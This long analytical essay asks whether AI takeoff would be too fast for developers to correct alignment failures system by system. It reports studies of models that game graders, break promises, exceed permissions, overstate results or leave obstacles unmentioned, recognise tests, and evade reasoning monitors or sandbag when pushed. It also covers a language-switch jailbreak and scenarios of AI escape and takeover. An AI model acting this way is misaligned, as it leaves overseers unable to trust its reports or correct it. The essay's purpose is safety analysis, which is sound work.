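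That formula assumes a middling degree of substitution between labour and computing power, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If staff become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, companies raise their ratio of computing power to staff by σ per cent. When σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and enough good researchers can make up for scarce computers, for instance by choosing their experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon add very little unless they get more computers. The formula in the appendix sets σ to exactly 1.

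Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r also be above 1. If σ is below 1, the available chips cap research effort, however many AI researchers join in. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. In that case human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

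They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year. They compared wages with the cost of renting chips, and looked at how much computing power the companies used per employee. They then estimated σ in two ways.

The simpler version counts raw computing power. Its price fell sharply compared with wages, and the companies responded by using much more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing power are strong substitutes and an explosion is possible.

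The alternative version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. If a company's computing power for research grows 100-fold, but its best models also take 100 times as much computing power to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before, and each one costs a lot more. In the data, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, but the companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power. If people could have replaced the experiments, the companies should have hired more people instead. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

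Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether a researcher needs computing power as such or experiments near the frontier. Neither conclusion deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures on research computing power for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance, although that number has to be measured for the second version. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

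Better algorithms wouldn't remove the bottleneck by themselves, because they improve the efficiency of research and frontier training equally. Better extrapolation from small models to large ones might, because a company that can learn what it needs from models a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, but AI researchers could keep loosening the constraint if they kept getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and they consider the overall evidence on computing power mixed.

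A bottleneck could also allow a large acceleration before it stopped the loop. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case that corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold, so a year's progress would take 12 days. At a σ of 0.5, the same formula allows at most a doubling of the pace if labour and computing power have equal weight. For anyone who hopes to fix alignment failures between one system and the next, the size of the limit therefore matters at least as much as whether there is one.

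### Slow tasks and long training runs

Some research tasks may be hard to automate. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their present speed, the whole process would go only ten times as fast. At 99 per cent, it could go 100 times as fast. Much of the acceleration might therefore come late, when AI takes over the last few tasks. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

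The biggest training runs can also last three months or more, which would be a long wait if progress were ten times as fast as today. Companies could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or shorten the runs with more efficient methods. If neither worked well enough, training time would limit the pace of progress, and each new system might differ more from the one before. Users, and even safety researchers, could then see the large steps between systems that worry Ord, even if the research itself advanced smoothly.

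Data may also run short. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In programming and mathematics, AI can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, and AI research gives similarly quick feedback. Feedback in biology is usually slower because someone has to run the experiments. An intelligence explosion might therefore make AI vastly better at improving AI well before it becomes equally good at laboratory science.

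Any explosion must eventually end, because r must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software could still improve between a millionfold and ten-thousand-trillionfold after AI automates AI research. That range rests more on assumptions about the limits than on measurement. Effective computing power for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate the remaining improvement would equal 6 to 16 years of AI progress. MacAskill's best guess, three to five years of progress in one year, is below even the low end of that range.

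### A new kind of AI

Byrnes expects a sharp takeoff that needs no feedback. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the human brain shows what is possible. He sees the cortex as more or less a single learning algorithm, built from about 100 million similar units and simple enough for the genome to specify. Evolution changed it little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people used it to invent farming, computers and rockets, which had no obvious connection with survival on the savannah. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, but Byrnes thinks that whoever finds out will be able to build AI that learns any job by itself and might need only one gaming graphics card to train.

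He guesses that going from the point where such AI seems irrelevant to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, which fifteen people could do in at most two years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI systems automate their own research, the same progress takes millions of person-years of work.

Byrnes's number is so low because he thinks the new AI wouldn't learn mainly by imitation. Language models copy patterns in human text, which quickly makes them useful but helps them less in going beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games without copying human players. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes very little more.

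This also answers Christiano's point that a worse version of a technology usually comes first. Byrnes can agree that worse versions will exist, but expect them to be so unimpressive next to language models that hardly anybody will use them, invest in them or learn much about safety from them.

Christiano's broader objection is that if a much more powerful and lucrative kind of AI were possible, somebody should have found it already. Large companies compete hard for improvements, so there shouldn't be many huge ones left for a small team to find. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he gives a few examples of valuable ideas that people could have had much earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction.

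Suitcase wheels are a weak comparison because nobody was spending billions of dollars to find a better suitcase. Byrnes's better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. When he wrote in 2025, a million-dollar prize and the promise of lasting fame had not produced a proof, and he argued that the eventual proof might still be fairly simple. The example shows that strong incentives can fail for a very long time, but mathematicians have had a proof since November 2026, found with the help of AI. This fits badly with Byrnes's expectation that language models will remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine or a code editor.

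If language models can help find such proofs, they might also find the new kind of AI, as some of Byrnes's critics expect. The two mechanisms would then be parts of one process, with feedback first and a jump later. Byrnes replies that he doesn't much care who makes the discovery, because he worries about what happens afterwards. This is a fair reply about the dangers of the new AI, but who makes the discovery affects how much warning people get. A discovery by millions of AIs doing research would come after a period of obviously accelerating progress, whereas 15 people with a few graphics cards could make one in a world that looked much like today's.

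Christiano's side also argues that copying, speeding up and enlarging AI systems are powerful ways to make them more useful, and that developers can do all of this before an AI reaches human level. The gains would then make up for the AI's other weaknesses early on, instead of arriving all at once at the end. Byrnes answers that progress can be gradual only if something holds it back. That obstacle would have to allow the new AI to do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. This is more a challenge to his critics than a proof. Language models have needed a long series of improvements, and Byrnes has to argue that this is because they depend on data and computing power in a way that brain-like AI would not.

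Feedback would make takeoff fast but continuous, because capability would grow along with research effort. A new kind of AI could cause a discontinuous jump, and estimates of r and σ are almost no help in judging how likely that is. A shortage of computing power might prevent a software intelligence explosion, but it would hardly hinder a team whose AI ran on a graphics card.

### The evidence in late 2026

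AI companies have automated a lot of their research, but there is little evidence that this has made progress much faster. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

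If AI did 26 per cent of the work in no time and people did the remaining 74 per cent at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, if AI does many tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. The growth of the share matters more, because a company that went from 1 to 26 per cent in five months might soon reach 90.

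Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. The company had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more enthusiastic. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements need not conflict, because "recursive self-improvement" here includes AI that helps human scientists design, train and debug its successors, and such help can contribute a lot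 without making the whole process significantly faster. Things may also have changed in a month. But Kavukcuoglu's remark included no measurement, and the head of an AI company has obvious reasons to make its methods sound exciting, so the October finding is the better evidence on pace.

Epoch AI tested a more demanding skill in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments but failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention. If this failure is typical, coming up with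 new ideas is one of the tasks that could slow the loop even when AI writes nearly all the code. However, Epoch AI tested only one task, and companies have since released stronger models.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the recent growth in AI capabilities has come from better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, a figure outsiders had typically overestimated. This helps the case for a software intelligence explosion, because it shows that software can improve a great deal without ever-larger training runs. It also casts doubt on the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. If a company's research computing power grows while its training runs do not, the ratio between the two is far from constant,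 and the company can run more full-scale experiments each year.

Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so it remains a bottleneck. Companies could find better algorithms because they had a growing number of computers to search with. Nobody has yet seen what happens when the number of AI researchers multiplies without a similar increase in chips.

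Experts still disagree about what comes next. In 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicted that AI would become reliable at many tasks it could then barely do, but not intelligent enough to transform whole fields. AI has already gone further than that in mathematics. Chan and colleagues think that the productivity gains from AI are still too small to set off an explosion but are probably getting close. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, AI will be able to handle months-long research projects by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues say that policymakers should take seriously even the full automation of AI research within a few years, but they don't estimate how likely it is, or how likely the explosion that might follow is.

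## Fixing alignment failures as they appear

A software intelligence explosion would give developers less time to correct each AI system, and the sudden discovery of a new kind of AI could leave them no intermediate systems to correct. How much either would harm iterative alignment depends on what a round of correction involves. In a successful round, a system fails, somebody notices, researchers work out the cause, developers fix it, and the fix still works on the next system. If any step fails, the round does little to make later systems safer.

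Microsoft's Bing chatbot had an alignment failure that was fixed after it appeared. In 2023 a persona of the chatbot called Sydney tried to break up a New York Times journalist's marriage and turned hostile when that failed. The failure was obvious and did little lasting harm, and developers found ways to prevent it. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), points out that two years later ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and very rarely showed open hostility of this kind.

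Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes to rely on such rounds for early AGI. Developers would make it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let them change course if a model turns out to be misaligned, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. The plan can succeed even if nobody solves alignment in advance, but developers would need enough rounds before the first critical try, and the steps between systems would have to be small enough for lessons from one to apply to the next.

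### Eight rounds or one

If a round takes three months, a 24-month transition from human-level AI to superintelligence leaves time for eight rounds, and a four-month transition leaves time for one. Three months is realistic. OpenAI publishes a system card, a kind of safety report, with each major model. It published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* on 9 July 2026, its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November, at intervals of eight and eleven weeks. Some rounds will take longer than three months, because a fault can persist through several releases.

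The number of rounds depends on both how long each round takes and how long takeoff lasts. If a company could cut a round to two weeks, even the four-month transition would have room for eight rounds.

Eight rounds can still be too few if the last step is large. Suppose that capability rises from 100 to 1,000 over the 24 months, on the same index, where 100 is the level of a good human professional. Suppose also that people can't stop a misaligned system that scores above 600. The table shows two ways of spreading the rise over eight rounds.

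| | Even steps | Small steps, then a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 100 | 100 |
| After round 1 | 133 | 110 |
| After round 2 | 178 | 121 |
| After round 3 | 237 | 133 |
| After round 4 | 316 | 146 |
| After round 5 | 422 | 161 |
| After round 6 | 562 | 177 |
| After round 7 | 750 | 195 |
| After round 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With even steps, the first critical try is the system at 750. Developers have had seven rounds of practice before it, the last on a system at 562, so their newest lessons have to still apply after an increase of a third. With a jump at the end, they get all eight rounds before the first critical try, but the best system they have studied is only at 195. Their lessons then have to apply after a fivefold increase, and the extra round of practice hardly makes up for that.

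A sudden jump at the end of two years can leave developers about as badly prepared as a four-month takeoff. In the four-month case, if capability grows at a steady rate, it goes from 100 to 562 during the only round and passes 600 less than four days later. More time before the sudden jump would help only if the system at 195 already had the faults that matter at 1,000.

### The dispute over one shot

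*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that humanity will get only one chance to align a superintelligence. People normally solve hard engineering problems by learning from failures, but a failure to align a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

Collier objected in her review that this assumes today's AI systems are too different from superintelligence to teach us anything about it. She argued that if progress is continuous, developers will have more than one chance, even if progress is also fairly fast. Her argument, like Google DeepMind's, relies on small steps, not on a long takeoff. She also noted that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but developers have had plenty of time to study systems in that range.

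In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms (2025) denied that the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needs a fast takeoff. Harms, who works at MIRI, agreed that a long, slow period with weaker AI would help. But the "it" in the book's title is a misaligned superintelligence able to take over the world. If a weaker AI tries to take over and fails, developers learn something useful but still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

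Harms compared the situation to detecting an asteroid so late that people can launch only one mission to deflect it, even though they already have spacecraft and know a lot about flying them. On Harms's reading, Yudkowsky considers current alignment work relevant but insufficient.

In a reply below the essay, Collier conceded that she had overstated the book's reliance on an intelligence explosion, and suggested that the central question was whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance. She argued that a misaligned superintelligence might not be able to take over the world, unless that ability is part of the definition. Designing a biological weapon, for example, might require many slow laboratory experiments however clever the AI was, and people and other AI systems would respond to what it did. There might be a wide range of systems that surpass human experts but can't defeat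 everyone.

On the invented index, Collier thinks the danger line may be far above 600, with many superhuman systems below it to practise on. If each new system were a third more capable than the last, each doubling of the line would add two or three rounds of practice. She claims only that gradual progress gives people a decent chance, and she agrees that the risk is unacceptably high but disputes the book's near-certainty.

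In a long comment in the same discussion, one participant predicted that successive waves of AI would take on more and more control of the world, much as genetically engineered people might gradually come to hold most of the powerful jobs. No single system would be decisive, and nobody would create "the superhuman" in one step. At each stage, developers could release imperfect systems, watch them fail and correct their successors, as they did after Sydney.

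Another participant answered that the argument is about the first system people can't control, whatever its level of intelligence. Anyone who denies that such a system will exist has to believe that people can contain failures at every stage, including the most advanced. That position is coherent, but it requires a lot more than smooth progress.

### Several AIs instead of one

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already examined the possibility that no single AI becomes decisive. His *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) ties the first critical try to the moment when AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. He distinguishes four ways this could happen.

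| What would defeat humanity | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Several AIs that coordinate | Depend less on AIs to restrain other AIs, or prevent them from coordinating |
| Several AIs that seek power separately within a short period | Hard to avoid, because preventing coordination is not enough |
| Several AIs that seek power separately over a long period | Notice and correct each attempt before the next one |

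A gradual transition might rule out one AI defeating humanity alone without ruling out the other cases. People might need other superintelligent AIs to stop a superintelligent hacker or supervise a superintelligent assistant. Those AIs could then together have enough power to defeat humanity, although none could do so alone. Carlsmith thinks some group of AIs will probably have this much power eventually if development continues unabated.

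Calendar time matters most in the last case. If people need three months to regain control of an AI that has escaped from a laboratory and started to gather resources, they can deal with it before a second, unconnected AI escapes six months later. If the second escapes only a few days after the first, they face both at once. This could happen even if each AI was only slightly more capable than its predecessor.

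Carlsmith doesn't think having a first critical try makes failure likely. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in lower-stakes conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. The worry about AI is that the practice conditions may not be similar enough.

### What has to carry over

Yudkowsky defended the one-shot argument again in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. One of his examples is the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapour had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers had experience with earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but no test on Earth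 reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

Yudkowsky also disputes the expectation that gradual progress will save people, using the German invasion of France in 1940 as an analogy. German battalions came through a gap in France's border defences one after another. The process was continuous, but France could not rebuild its defences between the arrival of the first battalion and the next.

These examples show that extensive practice and continuous change don't guarantee success on a single try, but they can't show how likely failure is with AI. One participant in the discussion of *Irretrievability* called this a quantitative disagreement about how much transfers from weaker systems to stronger ones, and thought nothing in the essay could settle it. Yudkowsky's defenders complained that critics keep treating him as if he thought we learn nothing from earlier systems, when he claims we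 won't learn enough.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) asks why there should be a sharp boundary between AI weak enough to study safely and the first AI that could cause an irreversible disaster. He argues that without a sudden jump in capability, correcting systems step by step could continue to work.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that the AI's opportunities change even if its abilities hardly do. You can't find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. On the index, a system at 601 could behave very differently from one at 599 because it is the first that would gain by turning against its developers. Continuous progress alone can't refute this argument, since it doesn't depend on a jump in capability.

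The argument requires a lot of the AI, which must want something its developers don't want, judge correctly when it could win, and behave well until then. If it acts too early, developers can catch it and learn from the attempt. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, made a similar point in a comment that a reader quoted below Yudkowsky's essay, saying that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it competently.

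Small gains in capability can also come with large changes in the things a safeguard depends on. In the fictional part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable starts to think in a way that its monitors can't follow, and becomes more capable as a result. Collier called this a story about a sudden jump. One participant replied that an update could just as easily make an AI's reasoning unreadable to its monitors without making the AI more capable.

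The book gives a real example of a safeguard that failed in this way. In late 2022, companies trained their chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users were still finding that it helped to ask in Portuguese. The safeguard failed without any leap in capability, because the training carried over to other languages less well than developers had assumed.

Optimists have to show either that people will always be able to stop misaligned AI or that lessons from the last safe systems will hold for the first dangerous ones. Continuous progress makes the second claim more plausible but doesn't prove it. Pessimists have to show that there is a point of no return and that enough changes at that point to defeat safeguards that had worked until then. To claim that doom is nearly certain, they also have to show that these changes would defeat every safeguard people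 could develop before then. The examples of space probes and border defences fall well short of showing that.

### Faults that training hides

More rounds are useful only if failures show up. In the 2022 discussion of Shlegeris's post on takeoff speed, alignment researcher John Wentworth doubted that they would. He argued that developers remove the faults they can see, so the systems that look best will be those whose remaining faults are hardest to see. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A model can therefore earn a good rating by hiding a problem.

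Shlegeris replied that people would notice slight misalignment in products they use all the time, as they noticed that Facebook's news feed was optimizing for clicks. He added that small catastrophes would also make the danger more obvious. Wentworth answered that Facebook had good reason to fix the feed because users disliked it. He argued that an echo chamber is more stable because each user sees what they want to see. He expected the worst faults to be ones that nobody noticed or connected with the news feed.

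Facebook's history partly supports both of them. Outsiders noticed the echo chambers, so independent study can reveal problems that customers miss. But they noticed only after the feed had become enormously popular. Wentworth admitted he had no widely recognized example of a truly invisible fault, and said he would expect this. We would also expect this if such faults were rare, so the lack of examples supports neither side.

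Suppose that a system has 80 visible faults and 20 hidden ones, and that each round of fixes removes half of the remaining visible faults. After one round, 60 faults are left, and after eight, about 20 are left, nearly all of them hidden. If slow progress gives developers time for eight rounds instead of one, they end up with about a third as many faults. But because they see almost no faults by then, they may believe that they have finished. Another eight rounds of the same kind would leave the 20 hidden faults in place.

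Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a hidden fault can also grow during training. A grader, usually an automated process, scores the model's work, and the model may learn to do what it believes the grader rewards, whether or not its developers want that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model acts exactly like an aligned one.

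The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, told the two apart by changing what the models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents that said the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

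| | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, although the trend was stronger on some tests than others. When the conflict in the documents was only between users and developers, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training.

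This supports Wentworth's worry, because training made the models better at their tasks and also strengthened a tendency that ordinary tests can't detect. But researchers did detect it, in a model that couldn't have taken over the world, which is what iterative alignment is supposed to achieve. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the tendency remains in the models that companies release after safety training.

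Fixing the fault may be harder than finding it. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing a reward-seeking model for misbehaving may teach it only that the grader penalizes that behaviour in that setting. Its test scores would improve while its underlying tendency stayed the same. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on a wider range of situations, but a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards would score well in all of them.

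### Models that recognize tests

A developer can't safely give a model a real chance to take over, so it has to invent situations in which the model seems able to get away with misbehaving. Such a test is much less informative if the model realizes it is being tested.

OpenAI seemed to make an impressive correction in 2026. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test OpenAI built after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The test measures whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, went beyond its authorized target in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, which followed eight weeks later, never did.

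The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* disputes this result, partly because the model may have recognized the test. For example, a model that still misbehaved 48 per cent of the time when it thought the situation was real, but recognized nine tests out of ten and behaved perfectly in those, would misbehave in fewer than 5 per cent of tests. It would have more than a one-in-three chance of a spotless record over 20 trials, but less than a 1 per cent chance over 100. A perfect score over many trials therefore means either that the model has really improved or that it recognizes almost every test.

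Apollo Research was similarly cautious after running its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment, because the model recognized tests so often.

Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers, but this too has become less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the new model has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. This doesn't show that the model would do so without such pressure. OpenAI responded by using considerable computing power to monitor all external use in which the model works with tools.

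The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued the trend. It showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages from the system card that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Even a perfectly aligned model might recognize a test. But if the trend continues, developers will learn less from each round about how their models behave when nobody is testing them.

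Some faults are still fairly easy to find. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI greatly reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The instructions help Codex users but don't change the models themselves, so they are closer to the patches MIRI expects than to the deeper repairs Shah hopes for.

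A slower takeoff would give developers more time for deeper repairs and for methods like that of Højmark and colleagues. They changed the models' beliefs through training, partly because a model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. Developers would learn very little if they spent the extra months repeating tests that their models already recognize.

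## Getting AI systems to help with safety research

Extra months only help developers who can use them to design better tests and more thorough fixes. AI systems might do that work much faster than people can. The plan is to use systems that are good enough to do safety research, but can't yet escape human control, to help make their successors safe.

### The window for AI help

Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes the plan as a contest between two feedback loops. In one loop, AI systems help companies build more capable AI systems. In the other, people use safe AI systems to help make more capable systems safe, so that they can use those too. Developers have to keep the safety loop ahead of the capability loop or hold the capability loop back, and AI could help with either. Besides alignment research, Carlsmith lists securing computers against rogue AI, forecasting risks and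 helping rivals negotiate commitments they can check as useful jobs for AI.

He breaks one version of the plan into five steps, roughly as follows:

1. Reach the "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to transform safety work but couldn't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken.
2. Stay there for as long as possible.
3. Get the AI systems to do safety work as well as they can.
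4. Have them do an enormous amount of it.
5. Hope that things are a lot better after that.

A big enough jump in capability would make the plan fail at its first step. Suppose AI can transform safety research once it reaches 150 on the invented index, where a good human professional scores 100, and could defeat humanity at 600. If each system scores a third higher than the last, developers get five systems in the window between those scores, at 150, 200, 267, 356 and 474. If one system scores 120 and the next scores 700, they get none. Carlsmith also worries that there may be no window, or that AI will pass through it too quickly for anyone to use it.

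Some critics think people would need to solve alignment before they could trust an AI to work on it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), answers that the first AI helpers only need to match top human experts at alignment research. Making these helpers safe should be no harder than making a superintelligence safe, so anyone who thinks people could eventually align a superintelligence without AI help should expect that people could make the helpers safe too. MIRI's leaders reject that premise. As Carlsmith understands them, they think people are not currently clever enough to solve alignment and should enhance human intelligence first.

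After the first helpers, developers would continue in stages. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a chain in which each generation of AI provides the evidence that the next one isn't secretly working against its developers. The hope is that each step will be small enough for the current generation to do the safety research its successor requires. The plan therefore needs small steps throughout, but this doesn't determine how quickly developers can take them.

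### Safety work for each step in capability

A good outcome depends on how much safety work developers finish for each gain in capability. If AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, as Google DeepMind hopes, that amount stays the same.

The speedups in capabilities and safety research stop cancelling out if some of the safety work can't go any faster. Suppose the next step in capability and the research needed to make it safe each take 12 months at today's pace, but a tenth of the safety work, or 1.2 months, can't be sped up. If everything else goes ten times faster, the other 10.8 months of safety work take 1.08 months, so the safety research takes about 2.3 months in total, while the capability step takes only 1.2.

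| Pace of research | Next capability step | Safety work for that step | Safety time divided by step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12 months | 12 months | 1 |
| 2 times | 6 months | 6.6 months | 1.1 |
| 5 times | 2.4 months | 3.4 months | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 1.2 months | 2.3 months | 1.9 |
| 30 times | 0.4 months | 1.6 months | 3.9 |

If a company continues at ten times the pace without waiting for the safety work, it takes ten steps in a year but finishes the safety work for only about five. More AI researchers wouldn't solve this. Even if they did nine-tenths of the safety work instantly, the rest would take 1.2 months, which is as long as a whole step, or three steps at 30 times the pace. The company could instead start the slow work early or wait about a month before each step.

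Capability research has slow parts too, such as training runs that last three months. If a tenth of the capability work also could not be sped up, both kinds of research would take 2.3 months and the gap would disappear. A fast takeoff therefore threatens AI-assisted safety research mainly to the extent that safety research has slow parts that capability research lacks.

### The slow parts

Human judgement is the most obvious candidate. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge its quality. Capability researchers can often check whether a number, such as a score on a coding test, has gone up. In ordinary science, people can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

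Much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. Researchers can look inside a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like, and they often need less computing power than capability researchers do. AI might speed up this kind of safety research more than it speeds up capability research.

However, researchers also have to decide what the experiments imply about a system that nobody has risked deploying. Carlsmith expects some of this work to be conceptual, but he thinks automated experiments could help people learn to check it. For example, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the AI to reach the right answers. If a method for checking research done by AI works there, researchers would have some reason to trust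 the method on questions whose answers nobody knows.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, are more worried. They argue that safety research could go badly wrong even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. Like Wentworth, they expect training for human approval to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss. AI researchers trained the same way may also have the same blind spots, which makes it hard to combine their findings.

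If five studies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 1 in 20 chance that they share a flawed assumption that makes them all wrong, the risk is at least 1 in 20. Running another hundred studies with the same assumption would not bring the risk below that.

Capability researchers also make mistakes, but they usually find out and can try again. One commenter on plans of this kind pointed out that capability researchers can ultimately check their progress against things like revenue, while safety researchers have to rely on fallible human judgement. Safety researchers may have this disadvantage however hard they work.

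Some experiments will also take a long time. Carlsmith notes that if the first, most expensive stage of training tends to produce models that scheme against their developers, researchers may have to repeat that stage in many different ways to get a model that doesn't. Their experiments would need much more computing power, and safety research would lose one of its advantages.

Agreement among people may be slower still. In the 2022 discussion of Shlegeris's post on takeoff speed, one participant argued that research needs elapsed time as well as labour. Everyone with a supercomputer would have to understand and apply the results, and scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics. A company far ahead of the others may only have to convince its own staff, whereas if six companies are close together, all six have to be convinced. Having many developers could therefore make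 this hope harder to fulfil, even at the same pace of progress.

The same participant pointed out that if safety research takes a year longer than takeoff, it comes too late, even if takeoff is slow.

### What AI has done so far

AI has already beaten human experts at a safety research problem, in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), a study published by Anthropic. Chan and colleagues mention this result in their case for taking an intelligence explosion seriously.

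The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. The score is the fraction of the performance gap between the two models that a method closes. If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong one would reach 80 per cent with perfect training labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70 per cent scores 0.5.

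Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a task that involved judging chatbot answers. A team of nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task, proposing their own ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They reached 0.97 within five days. Their combined work took 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

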